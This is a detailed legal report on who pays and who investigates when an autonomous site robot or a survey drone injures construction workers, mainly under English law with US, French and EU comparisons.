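Replacing a driver with software makes it harder for the injured electrician to claim compensation. If a careless labourer had driven a small truck into her, the labourer's employer would have been vicariously liable, meaning it would have had to pay for its employee's negligence. But in July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues concluded in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions. They wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce,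 a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The electrician therefore has to find a person who was careless earlier. Perhaps the engineer sent the robot out during a shift change, or a manager ignored previous near misses.

### What her own employer owes her

The subcontractor that employs the electrician has no control over the robot, but may still have to pay. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is "non-delegable", which means the employer remains liable if it leaves the job to someone else who does it badly. In 1987 the House of Lords applied this rule to a young deckhand whose employer had sent him to work on another company's tug. The captain moved off before the deckhand had finished untying the ropes, and the deckhand's employer was liable.

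The electricians' employer relies on the principal contractor's site rules to keep its staff away from the robot. If the principal contractor's engineer was careless, the electrician has a good argument that she can claim against her own employer.

The law is less clear when nobody was careless. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the Taskforce's final statement adds that a firm with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the firm had to prevent, even if the firm wasn't negligent in allowing the AI's use. But the duty has traditionally been to ensure that reasonable care is taken, not to guarantee safety. A court would need some standard for deciding whether the robot itself had fallen short, perhaps by comparing it with a careful driver. The statement is not binding and, at least according to the summary, doesn't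 discuss robots that belong to another firm on the same site.

The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats an employer as negligent if it provides equipment with a defect that is a third party's fault. One of the principal contractor's own labourers could use the Act if the robot's maker had wired the brakes badly. The electrician couldn't, because her employer didn't provide the robot.

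### Proving what the robot did

Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. In a 2009 case about a plane crash, the Privy Council reasoned that aircraft don't usually crash and that it was fair to expect the operator to explain why this one did. A court might take the same view of a robot that drives into someone in a well-lit corridor.

It may be hard to find out why an accident happened, though. The Law Commission cites an example from a textbook on AI law of a self-driving car that hits a lamppost. The car may have malfunctioned or swerved to avoid a pedestrian. With conventional software, an expert could find out which happened, but with machine learning even an expert might not be able to.

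Several firms' mistakes can also combine to cause an accident. Suppose the robot detected the electrician late, its brakes were worn and a pallet blocked its view. If any two of these faults would have been enough to cause the collision, each of the three firms responsible could say that the accident would have happened without its own mistake. In some such cases, a claimant under English law may need to show only that a firm's breach "materially contributed" to the harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce saw no reason in principle why this rule couldn't apply to AI.

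If the electrician was partly to blame, for example because she had stepped over a barrier, the court reduces her damages. If she was 25% to blame, she gets £30,000 instead of £40,000.

### The drone claim

*Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* makes an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage on the ground "without proof of negligence or intention or other cause of action". Parliament first enacted the rule in 1920, and its wording has hardly changed.

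Section 76 sets no minimum size for an aircraft. In 2024 the Law Commission provisionally concluded that the lack of an onboard pilot makes no difference to how this rule works. Its final report concluded that strict liability will continue to function effectively for drones, according to the Commission's summary. No reported English judgment appears to have applied the rule to a small drone. Small drones are exempt from most of the Air Navigation Order, but that exemption doesn't affect the 1982 Act. On its wording, section 76 also covers drones flying indoors, which drone regulation may not cover.

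The rule applies only while an aircraft is "in flight, taking off or landing". If the drone cuts a roofer's hand while sitting on its pad with its rotors turning, the roofer may have to prove negligence, unless a court decides that the drone was already taking off. The rule does not cover a battery fire in the closed dock. Section 76 has no exception for hacking, so the survey firm would have to pay even if a stranger took control of the drone and crashed it.

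The electrician's carelessness could reduce her compensation more in the drone case than in the robot case. Section 76 doesn't apply if the injured person's negligence "caused or contributed to" the damage. Courts in England and Wales haven't decided whether such negligence defeats the claim or only reduces it. If she had ignored a marshal and was 25% to blame, she would receive £30,000 if the claim were reduced and nothing under section 76 if it were defeated. She could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but would have to prove fault. A leading textbook on air law, which the Law Commission cites, favours reduction, relying on an Australian decision from 1987. An English court would probably agree, because it would be odd for a rule designed to protect people on the ground to leave them with nothing over a small lapse.

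### Who owns a leased drone?

The 1982 Act doesn't define "owner". The Law Commission suggests that it means someone with a general property interest in the aircraft. Liability passes to the person hiring the aircraft if the hire is for more than 14 days and the owner employs no "pilot, commander, navigator or operative member of the crew". That could produce the following results on the tower:

| Arrangement | Who probably pays under section 76 |
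|---|---|
| The survey firm owns the drone | Survey firm |
| The survey firm hires it from a shop for ten days | The shop, even though it has no part in the flight |
| The survey firm leases it for a year and uses its own pilot | Survey firm |
| The principal contractor leases it for a year, and the supplier's employee monitors the flights | Supplier, if a remote pilot counts as a pilot here |
| The principal contractor leases it for a year, and the drone flies with no crew at all | Principal contractor, even if the lease makes the supplier responsible for the flights |

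The last result troubled the Law Commission. In 2024 it provisionally proposed that liability for a drone should pass to the lessee only if the lease also states that it flies under the lessee's responsibility. Its 2026 recommendations on civil liability cover insurance, trespass and nuisance, but not leases. Until the law changes, a contractor that leases a docked drone should ask the supplier for an indemnity (a promise to reimburse the contractor).

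### Five causes, two machines

The difference between the two claims is largest when nobody is clearly at fault.

| What went wrong | Robot: who probably pays | Drone: who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sent the machine out at a bad time | Principal contractor, once she proves carelessness | Owner |
| The firm using the machine skipped its maintenance | Principal contractor, once she proves carelessness | Owner |
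| The supplier released a badly tested update | Supplier, if she can prove it | Owner, who may recover the money from the supplier |
| A part failed without warning | The maker, if she can prove a defect; otherwise perhaps **nobody** | Owner |
| The electrician ignored a barrier | The careless firm, less her share of the blame | Owner, less her share, or perhaps **nobody** |

### Moving the loss between firms

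After paying the electrician, a firm or its insurer will look for someone else to share the cost. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a firm that is liable recover a fair share from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. If the electrician's employer paid the £40,000 only because of its non-delegable duty, a court could order the principal contractor to reimburse all of it. The electrician doesn't have to wait for the firms to settle this, because she can recover the full amount from any one of those liable.

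Section 76 has its own rule for a drone owner who is liable only under strict liability. Anyone else who is legally liable for the damage must indemnify the owner. If a crane driver carelessly swings a load into the drone, knocking it onto the electrician, the survey firm pays her and then recovers the whole sum from the crane firm. If nobody else was at fault, the survey firm bears the loss.

Site contracts often change who finally pays. Subcontractors commonly indemnify the principal contractor against injury claims, and plant hire terms often make the hirer responsible for a driver who comes with the machine. In 1987 the Court of Appeal upheld such a term after the driver of a hired excavator killed a man. English law bars businesses from excluding liability for negligently causing death or injury, but the court held that two firms could still agree which of them would pay, since their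 agreement didn't affect the rights of the man's widow.

A robot lease could contain a similar term that makes the principal contractor pay when the supplier's software causes an accident. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls businesses that deploy AI or build applications on it the "squeezed middle" when their contracts don't pass risk back up the supply chain. A contractor that signs the supplier's standard terms could end up in that position.

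### What the insurance covers

British employers must carry at least £5 million of insurance against claims by their own employees. That insurance would pay if the electrician claimed from her employer. A claim against the principal contractor would normally fall under its public liability policy, which the law doesn't generally require. Compulsory motor insurance doesn't apply, because the robot never goes on a road.

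Under rules that Britain kept from the EU, every commercial drone flight needs third-party insurance, and flying without it is an offence. Recreational drones under 20 kg are exempt. The minimum cover for any aircraft lighter than 500 kg is 750,000 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly £710,000 at the February 2024 exchange rate.

That is more than enough for a broken shoulder but not for a young worker's broken spine, since lifelong care can cost several million pounds. The survey firm would owe any shortfall, but it may have few assets besides the drone, so the worker might not recover the full amount even though the firm is strictly liable.

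In *Part three* of the guidance for construction firms that Croft and Rhodes began, Rhodes and Booton (2026) warn that drone insurance policies may have limits and exclusions, and may require the firm to follow aviation rules. Policies may also exclude liability that a firm has accepted by contract, so a small survey firm that signs the principal contractor's standard indemnity could be promising money that its insurer won't pay. General public liability policies often exclude aircraft. The principal contractor should check both policies before the first flight.

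Drivers in Britain fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced cars, but there is no equivalent for drones. The Government has looked at this problem in its review of drone insurance, and the Law Commission wants that review to cover several drones flying at once, the risk of each operation, access to accident data, and war risks. Basing minimum cover on risk would make more sense than the present weight bands, which require the same cover for a 4 kg drone over a busy pavement and a 400 kg one over a field.

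### Claiming from the maker

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer or importer of a defective product liable for injuries it causes, without proof of negligence. The Act protects anyone who is hurt, not only consumers, so the electrician can use it even though a business leased the robot. She must prove that the robot's safety was not what "persons generally are entitled to expect" and that the defect caused her injury.

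Proving a defect is difficult when a robot works well almost all the time. An injured worker might show that its detector missed her once, but the maker will reply that no detector is perfect. The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

Software updates expose a larger weakness. The Society for Computers and Law's report *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* explains the Taskforce's view that the Act typically covers AI only when embedded in a physical product. If the robot was safe in March and a download in June made it pass closer to people, it is doubtful that the download counts as a product, and the maker can argue that the robot had no defect when it was supplied. The electrician might then have to prove negligence after all.

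The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to change this. The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, and supply would include downloads. Courts could presume a defect when a claimant faces exceptional difficulty with the evidence, and the producer could then try to disprove it. The Commission would also clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product. These proposals are not yet law, so they won't apply to injuries the robot causes this winter.

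The EU has already passed a law, Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, its definition of a product covers software, updates and AI. The directive allows courts to order makers to disclose evidence, and makers can't escape liability for a defective update under their control. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Someone injured in Lyon could therefore use a maker's breach of the Machinery Regulation's rules on detecting people against it in a compensation claim.

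The date the maker supplied the robot will matter for years. Two identical robots could work on the same floor in Lyon under different liability rules because one reached the market a week before the other. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland is also due to adopt the directive, so an electrician in Belfast may soon have a better claim against a robot's maker than an electrician in Bristol.

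### Workers who can't sue their employer

In the United States, who pays depends mainly on who employs the injured person. State workers' compensation schemes pay for medical treatment and part of lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the employee generally can't sue the employer, even for negligence. Lawyers call this the "exclusive remedy" rule. Most states make narrow exceptions, usually for deliberate harm. Texas unusually lets most private employers stay out of the scheme, but those that do lose this protection from lawsuits.

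Workers' compensation pays quickly but doesn't cover the whole loss. Suppose the electrician earns $1,500 a week and misses 12 weeks. A scheme that replaces two-thirds of her wages would pay $12,000 of the $18,000 she lost, or less if a waiting period or weekly cap applies. It would generally pay nothing for pain.

To recover the rest, she has to sue someone else, which is why injured American workers so often sue makers and other contractors. In the robot case, she could sue the general contractor, the supplier and the maker. But in many states, including Texas, the general contractor can gain the same immunity as her employer by arranging workers' compensation cover for the subcontractors' staff. She could then sue only the supplier and the maker. If she wins, her employer's insurer can usually reclaim what it has paid.

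The drone's involvement helps her claim much less than it would in England. Only a minority of states hold an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injuries on the ground, so she would generally need to prove that the survey firm was negligent or that the drone was defective. Federal drone rules don't require liability insurance.

The barrier can also leave the maker paying for the employer's mistake. If the electrician's employer never warned her about the robot and was mostly to blame, she still can't sue the employer, and in most states the maker can't recover a share of the damages from it either. A contract can shift that cost back to the employer, but many states restrict indemnities in construction contracts.

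In France, social security compensates injuries at work without proof of fault, and the worker generally can't bring an ordinary claim against the employer. French transport law also makes a drone's operator strictly liable for damage on the ground, although the injured person's own fault can reduce or defeat the claim.

### When the harm comes from a recording

Data protection law gives the electrician a separate claim. If the robot's camera records the accident and a supervisor shares the clip in a group chat, the electrician can claim compensation under the UK GDPR for any financial loss or distress the sharing causes, whoever was to blame for the collision. If two companies are joint controllers, she can recover the full amount from either.

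She still has to prove that the misuse harmed her. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that such claims do not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, but that a claimant's fear of misuse must be well founded. Awards tend to be small, so a claim may cost more to bring than it recovers. The firm might argue that the supervisor acted alone. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of spite. A supervisor who carelessly shares a clip at work is a different case, however.

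The footage may be more useful as evidence than as the subject of a claim. The electrician has a right to a copy of her personal data, which could include the video and the robot's record of how far away she was when it detected her. She should ask quickly, because a site that follows good privacy practice will delete most of its video within days.

Residents of the flats opposite have a weaker claim. Section 76 also prevents claims for trespass or nuisance based only on a flight at a reasonable height that complies with any Air Navigation Order. The Law Commission points out that this condition has little effect on drones, because most drone rules are elsewhere, and recommends requiring compliance with the rules that limit intrusion. A judge in 1977 suggested that constant surveillance of a house from the air might be a nuisance, but a drone that films only the tower twice a day does far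 less than that. If a resident appears in the footage, a data protection claim is more promising.

### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, he argued, it would be unfair to blame its maker or operator, which leaves nobody to blame.

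The law can compensate people without solving this problem, as the drone claim shows. Section 76 makes the owner pay whether or not anyone is to blame, and it would apply in the same way if the drone had only just learned its route. Blame matters only afterwards, when the owner tries to recover the money from someone else.

The argument is stronger for the robot, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But most accidents will involve human decisions about where the robot goes, who tests it and who warns the tradespeople. Pinsent Masons reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That shifts responsibility towards the developer rather than removing it, though the electrician would still have to prove her case against a company with far more technical knowledge.

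English law has always left victims to bear some of the losses from accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, as when a well-maintained machine breaks without warning. Autonomy could make such losses more common. When a driver injures someone through a momentary lapse, the employer pays because the driver was negligent, but a similar error by a robot may not involve negligence by anyone, even if the injury is the same and the robot makes fewer mistakes than the driver did.

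| Loss | Who pays in England |
|---|---|
| A drone in flight injures a worker or pedestrian | The owner or long-term lessee |
| A drone injury costs more than the insurance covers | The owner, as far as its assets allow |
| The robot injures a worker because a firm was careless | That firm, or possibly the worker's employer |
| A faulty download causes the robot to injure a worker | **Uncertain**: the supplier if negligent, or the maker if the 1987 Act applies |
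| The robot injures a worker, with no negligence or provable defect | **Probably nobody**, apart from sick pay and possibly a state disablement benefit |
| Someone misuses footage of a worker | The data controller, if the worker proves harm |
| An accident delays other contractors | Whoever the contracts make responsible; otherwise **probably nobody** |
| Lawful flights annoy the neighbours | **Probably nobody** |

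Parliament could close the gap for robots by copying a rule it made for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates people the car injures while driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for mobile robots at work would make the firm using the robot pay first. Professor Löfstedt's objection would apply, because a careful firm would sometimes pay for an accident it couldn't have prevented. But the firm, unlike the electrician, chooses the robot, holds its records and can insure against the cost.

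Without waiting for Parliament to act, the principal contractor could promise in the site rules to compensate anyone the robot injures, without requiring proof of fault. It would first need its insurer to agree to cover the promise, since policies often exclude liability that a firm takes on voluntarily.

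## Who investigates and punishes after an accident?

After a serious drone accident on the tower, five British authorities could want the same evidence. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, looks for causes. HSE, the CAA, the ICO and the police can each start proceedings that end in a penalty. Each authority has its own reporting rules, so some may hear of the accident within minutes and others may never hear of it.

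### One accident, five authorities

Suppose the drone loses power at 14:07 on a Friday while hovering above the scaffold. It falls 12 m and breaks a scaffolder's collarbone. A technician from the survey firm then notices that the drone's memory card is missing. The card isn't encrypted and holds recognisable images of forty workers. The firm tells the principal contractor at 16:00.

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Why |
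|---|---|---|---|
| Without delay on Friday | Survey firm and its remote pilot | AAIB and police | The drone seriously injured someone |
| Monday, 14:07 | Survey firm | CAA | Same |
| Monday, 16:00 | Principal contractor | ICO | The missing images could put people at risk |
| Without undue delay | Principal contractor | The forty workers | Only if the risk to them is high |
| None | Scaffolder's employer | HSE | The accident must already go to the AAIB |

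The duty to tell the AAIB comes from *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. A serious injury includes any fracture except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose, so a broken collarbone counts. *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* add the duty to tell the local police. The AAIB has a 24-hour phone line, and its *Investigating accidents to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) asks operators to call if in doubt.

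A pilot has 72 hours to report an accident within the firm, and the firm has 72 hours from learning of it to tell the CAA. Here the pilot is an employee who watched the drone fall, so the firm should treat Monday as its deadline. If the firm finds a continuing safety risk, it must send the CAA a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the pilot's report and normally a final one within three months.

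The CAA's guidance on less serious events is inconsistent. *GM1 Article 19(2) Safety Information* limits compulsory drone reports to occurrences involving a death, a serious injury or a crewed aircraft. *UAS occurrence reporting* tells operators in the specific category to report every occurrence, including a lost radio link or a battery failure. The broader requirement probably comes from conditions in the operator's authorisation, so the survey firm should check its own.

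The 72 hours for reporting the data breach include the weekend. They start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which is why the survey firm, as a processor, must tell the principal contractor promptly. The contractor can send the ICO what it knows by Monday and add details later. If the card had been securely encrypted, the contractor probably wouldn't have to notify the ICO, though it would still have to record the loss. In 2018 the ICO fined Heathrow Airport £120,000, under the previous data protection law, after an employee lost an unencrypted memory stick holding personal details of ten people and of up to fifty security staff.

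### Why HSE may hear nothing

Employers normally report a broken bone to HSE under the *Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (RIDDOR). They must notify HSE by the quickest practicable means and, according to North East Lincolnshire Council's *Accidents and incidents*, send a report within 10 days. The limit is 15 days if the injury is reportable only because it keeps the worker off normal duties for more than seven days.

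However, regulation 14(6) exempts "anything which must be notified" to the AAIB under the air accident regulation from the reporting duties. The survey firm must notify the AAIB of this accident, so nobody has to report the injury to HSE.

On a literal reading, the exemption leaves the injured scaffolder's own employer with no duty to report his injury to anyone. Only a "person involved", such as the drone's owner, operator, crew or maintainer, has to notify the AAIB, and the scaffolding firm is none of these. HSE says the exemptions are meant to avoid duplicate reports, and by that reasoning the firm should still report, because it has sent nothing to the AAIB. The regulation's wording favours the literal reading, but an unnecessary report takes little effort, so the firm should send one.

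| What happens | Report to the AAIB? | Injury report to HSE? |
|---|---|---|
| The falling drone breaks the scaffolder's collarbone | Yes | No |
| The drone bruises him, he is off work for eight days, and only its propellers break | Only if a serious accident was highly likely | Yes, unless it has to go to the AAIB |
| A battery fire in the closed dock keeps a technician off work for two weeks | No | Yes |
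| The wheeled robot breaks an electrician's shoulder | No | Yes |

The exemption covers reports but not record-keeping, so the scaffolder's employer must still record the injury if it keeps him from his normal work for more than three days.

Few site managers will learn about the exemption from official guidance. HSE's *Reporting accidents in the air transport industry* doesn't mention it. HSE updated the page in August 2024, but it still cites the 1995 version of RIDDOR, which the 2013 regulations replaced.

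The exemption also means that HSE's figures will leave out most serious injuries from falling drones, even if HSE starts to record the type of machine involved.

### The same accident in Texas

Under American law, too, accident reports go to different agencies, and the injured worker's employer must always report a sufficiently serious injury.

- **OSHA:** the scaffolder's employer must report a death within 8 hours, and an in-patient hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. A death counts only if it happens within 30 days of the accident, and an admission only if it happens within 24 hours.
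- **National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB):** the drone's operator must immediately notify this federal accident investigator of a death or serious injury.
- **FAA:** the remote pilot must report within 10 calendar days if anyone is seriously injured or loses consciousness, or if the flight causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

The NTSB and the FAA define a serious injury differently. The NTSB counts most fractures, much as the AAIB does, while the FAA's guidance uses level 3 on a medical injury scale, which generally excludes a simple broken collarbone. The survey firm might therefore have to call the NTSB at once but have no duty to report to the FAA, unless the falling drone damaged the scaffold or the firm's waiver required a report.

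If doctors treated the scaffolder in the emergency room and sent him home, his employer would not have to report the accident to OSHA. Losing the memory card probably wouldn't require notice either, because state breach laws mostly protect items such as Social Security and bank account numbers and rarely cover ordinary photographs.

### Finding causes and finding fault

The AAIB investigates only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Its reports keep the people involved anonymous, and a safety recommendation creates no presumption that anyone was at fault. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who can't punish them.

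The other authorities have different purposes. HSE can stop work and prosecute. The CAA can also prosecute, or it can suspend the survey firm's authorisation, though its 2017 guidance allows suspension only for safety reasons, not as a punishment. The ICO can fine the principal contractor over the memory card whether or not anyone was to blame for the crash.

The AAIB's policy is to investigate any drone accident that causes a serious injury or happens under a CAA authorisation. It sends a team only for deaths, life-threatening injuries and significant safety problems. For a broken collarbone, it would probably investigate by correspondence, sending the pilot a form, analysing the recorded data and contacting the manufacturer.

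That approach is reasonable for a battery fault but may miss causes on the ground. A form sent to the pilot won't explain the contractor's work schedule, and HSE, which could ask about it, may not know about the accident.

### Statements, logs and the wreck

AAIB inspectors can summon the remote pilot and require them to answer questions and sign a declaration that their statement is true. Nobody may use the statement for anything except the safety investigation, unless a court decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to this and future investigations.

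The High Court had to strike that balance after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham Airshow in 2015 and killed eleven people. Sussex Police asked for the AAIB's material. In 2016 the court released film from cockpit cameras but not what the pilot had told investigators.

The protection covers what the pilot tells the AAIB but doesn't prevent another authority from asking the same questions. HSE inspectors can also require answers, under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. A court can't use those answers against the person who gave them, but it can use them against that person's employer. If the remote pilot tells HSE that a manager had ignored a warning about a swollen battery, prosecutors could use the answer to help convict the survey firm but not the pilot.

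Reports to the CAA also have some protection. The CAA may not use them to attribute blame or liability, so it needs other evidence to prosecute. The notice to the ICO has no equivalent protection, so the principal contractor could be describing its own breach to the authority that may fine it.

The drone's logs are harder to classify. Regulation 996/2010 restricts the use of flight data recorder recordings, and defines a flight recorder as a recorder installed to help accident investigations. Most small drones keep logs for maintenance and fault-finding. HSE could therefore argue that the restriction doesn't apply and ask the survey firm or the maker for a copy of the logs. If Parliament adopts the Law Commission's proposal for compulsory recorders on autonomous drones, those recorders would fit the definition, and their data would be harder to use in a prosecution.

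Physical evidence can't be copied. The AAIB may keep the wreck until its investigation ends, even during a parallel judicial investigation. It needs the judicial authorities' agreement before running a test that might destroy evidence, but it can go ahead if they haven't agreed within two weeks. It is doubtful whether HSE has this right to object, because it is a prosecutor rather than a court. Taking the battery apart to find the fault could leave HSE, and the survey firm's own expert, with nothing to test. When the AAIB finishes, any other body that is entitled to the wreck and intends to collect it has priority over the owner.

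The contractor has a data protection reason to search the scaffold for the missing memory card at once. But until investigators arrive, nobody may alter the accident site or move any part of the drone except for safety, to help injured people, or with express permission from the authorities controlling the site. The safety exception would cover making a damaged battery safe but not looking for a memory card, so the contractor should ask the AAIB and the police for permission to search, and whether either of them already has the card.

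The survey firm must also stop its routine deletion, because a "person involved" has to preserve documents and recordings connected with the accident. This duty overrides the short retention periods that are normally good practice. The principal contractor isn't a "person involved", but should still save the wheeled robot's video from that afternoon before it is overwritten.

### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

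The AAIB's investigation of a much larger drone shows how much an inquiry without blame can uncover. On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda was demonstrating the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg scale model of a racing aircraft, at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. The remote pilot lost control and operated the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 ft, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 m from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

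According to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II*, Alauda had not designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standard, and its workmanship was poor. The company had no safety management system, and several statements in the safety case it sent to the CAA were untrue. The kill switch, the only safety system on board, probably failed because it lost its radio signal.

The CAA had approved the flights without meeting Alauda or inspecting its aircraft. Alauda had identified 16 hazards that could be catastrophic and listed a precaution against each. The CAA accepted that these precautions reduced the risks enough, but they depended on sound equipment, which the CAA had not checked.

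The AAIB made 15 recommendations on the operator's procedures, airworthiness standards and the CAA's oversight. The first asked Alauda to build and test its aircraft to appropriate standards. Most of the others went to the CAA, and several matter for the tower's drone:

| Recommendation to the CAA | What the CAA did | AAIB's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Require detailed evaluation of onboard systems that reduce serious risks | Changed its guidance and planned a new risk assessment method | Adequate |
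| Review operators' radio surveys where a safety system needs a radio link | Advised operators to keep records | Not adequate |
| Set a minimum standard for safety systems | Improved its guidance but set no minimum | Adequate |
| Require data recorders on drones that fly under an authorisation | Recommended that operators consider them | Partially adequate |
| Ensure that operators have a safety management system before authorising them | Asked for parts of one as operations become more complex | Partially adequate |

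The CAA rejected some of the recommendations, arguing that a compulsory recorder or full safety management system would be disproportionate for many small operators, and that most small drones already log some data. A body that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it won't act, but the AAIB can't force it to act. The CAA's main response to the first recommendation in the table, the UK SORA risk assessment, came in April 2025, nearly six years after the accident.

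The most useful lesson for the tower concerns the kill switch, because the survey firm's pilot also depends on a radio link to halt the drone. After the accident, the CAA told the AAIB that it was unlikely to accept a safety system that needed a radio signal to work, and that it expected such systems to fail safe or activate when the link is lost. The principal contractor can ask the survey firm to show that its drone does this by cutting the link during a test flight over an empty site.

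### Can two authorities punish the same crash?

The principal contractor and the survey firm can each face a penalty for their own failures, and losing a memory card is a separate failure from dropping a drone. Problems arise when two authorities pursue one firm for the same conduct, such as the survey firm's decision to fly above the scaffold.

In Britain, section 18 of the Interpretation Act 1978 allows prosecution under more than one Act but prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence. A workplace offence and an aviation offence are different offences, so section 18 may not protect the survey firm. Judges can also stop a second prosecution that relies on substantially the same facts as the first. In *R v Beedie* (1997), a faulty gas fire killed a young tenant. HSE prosecuted the landlord, who pleaded guilty and paid a modest fine. Prosecutors then charged him with manslaughter,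 but the Court of Appeal held that the judge should have stopped the second case. If the tower's drone killed someone, an early HSE conviction could likewise prevent a manslaughter trial. This is one reason police normally lead the investigation of a death at work until they have ruled out manslaughter.

In Lyon, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would apply, because the drone rules and much of workplace safety law come from the EU. Article 50 prohibits trying or punishing someone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, and some administrative fines count as criminal. The leading case on parallel regulators is *bpost* (2022). In 2011, Belgium's postal regulator fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discount system. In 2012, the competition authority fined it €37.4 million over the same discounts. A court annulled the first fine in 2016.

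The CJEU held that the test is whether the facts are identical, regardless of the legal label or the interest each law protects. That favours the company. But the court added that two sets of proceedings can still be lawful if:

- clear rules let firms predict which conduct could lead to both
- the authorities coordinate and act within a short time of each other
- the penalties together are proportionate to the seriousness of the conduct.

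For the survey firm in Lyon, the aviation authority and the labour authorities would therefore have to work together from the start. If one fined the firm within months and the other opened its own case three years later, the firm would have a good argument against the second fine. British courts may take *bpost* into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU's legal system.

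A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU considered what an authority should do when its case depends on a law that another authority enforces. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Facebook's owner from combining users' data without proper consent, partly because it thought the practice breached the GDPR. The court held that a competition authority can find a GDPR breach if it needs to do so to decide its own case. But it must first check whether a data protection authority or court has already ruled on the conduct, and it can't contradict any such ruling. If in doubt, it must consult the data protection authority, and it can proceed alone if it gets no objection or no answer within a reasonable time.

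The ruling concerns competition authorities, but it rests on the general duty of public bodies to cooperate sincerely in applying EU law, so it probably extends to a labour inspector who thinks an employer's drone filming was unlawful. The inspector should ask CNIL before basing a decision on the GDPR. In Britain, HSE and the ICO have no such duty under EU law, and they could give the survey firm inconsistent instructions about how long to keep its flight videos.

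### How often do regulators punish anyone?

Published penalties over drones and mobile robots at work are rare. No HSE prosecution or OSHA citation for a drone or mobile robot striking a worker on a construction site appears to be public. Data protection authorities have published hardly any penalties involving these machines.

Aviation regulators have been more active. In 2015 the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan, a company that took aerial photographs of New York and Chicago, and it settled for $200,000 in 2017. In 2024 it announced proposed penalties totalling $341,413 against 27 people for drone flights between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. Those cases concern unsafe or unauthorised flying, and many were unrelated to work.

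The best-known workplace robot cases involve machines fixed in place. In 2016 a robot at the Ajin car parts factory in Alabama crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker who had gone into its work area to clear a fault. OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate. Prosecutors could rely on a detailed OSHA standard about cutting the power before maintenance, but they would often have no such standard for a drone or a wheeled robot.

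Accidents happen despite the lack of cases. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 23 of them involving mobile robots. Britain's AAIB received 746 reports of all kinds in 2021. Unmanned Airspace's *Drones “now account for a quarter of all UK aviation accident reports”* puts the share involving drones at a quarter, which would be almost 190. Many of those drones were probably damaged without hurting anyone, since the definition of an accident includes serious damage to the aircraft.

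Several features of the system would keep enforcement figures low even if accidents were common. Warnings and informal advice don't appear in public registers. HSE's registers sort cases by firm, industry and legal provision, so a case about a drone would look like any other breach of section 3. Reports are also scattered, and a CAA study of drone incidents noted that people could report to 13 other UK organisations. Because of the RIDDOR exemption, HSE may never open a file on the accidents most likely to justify a prosecution.

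The published record therefore can't show whether firms are using these machines safely or regulators are missing cases. The AAIB and HSE could find out fairly cheaply if the AAIB sent HSE the basic facts of every workplace drone injury, without the protected statements, and HSE recorded the type of machine involved.

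## Should one regulator be in charge?

If one regulator covered every machine at work, the survey firm would report the scaffolder's broken collarbone to the body that inspects building sites, so the report could not bypass HSE. The principal contractor would have one regulator to contact and one set of definitions to learn. None of the three jurisdictions has such a regulator. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether to merge regulators whose work overlaps, mostly in food, banking and border security, and their answers support different arrangements for the tower.

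### Overlap as a safeguard

The best-known defence of overlap is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the American political scientist Martin Landau. Landau began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Landau explained that an airliner is "a very redundant system".

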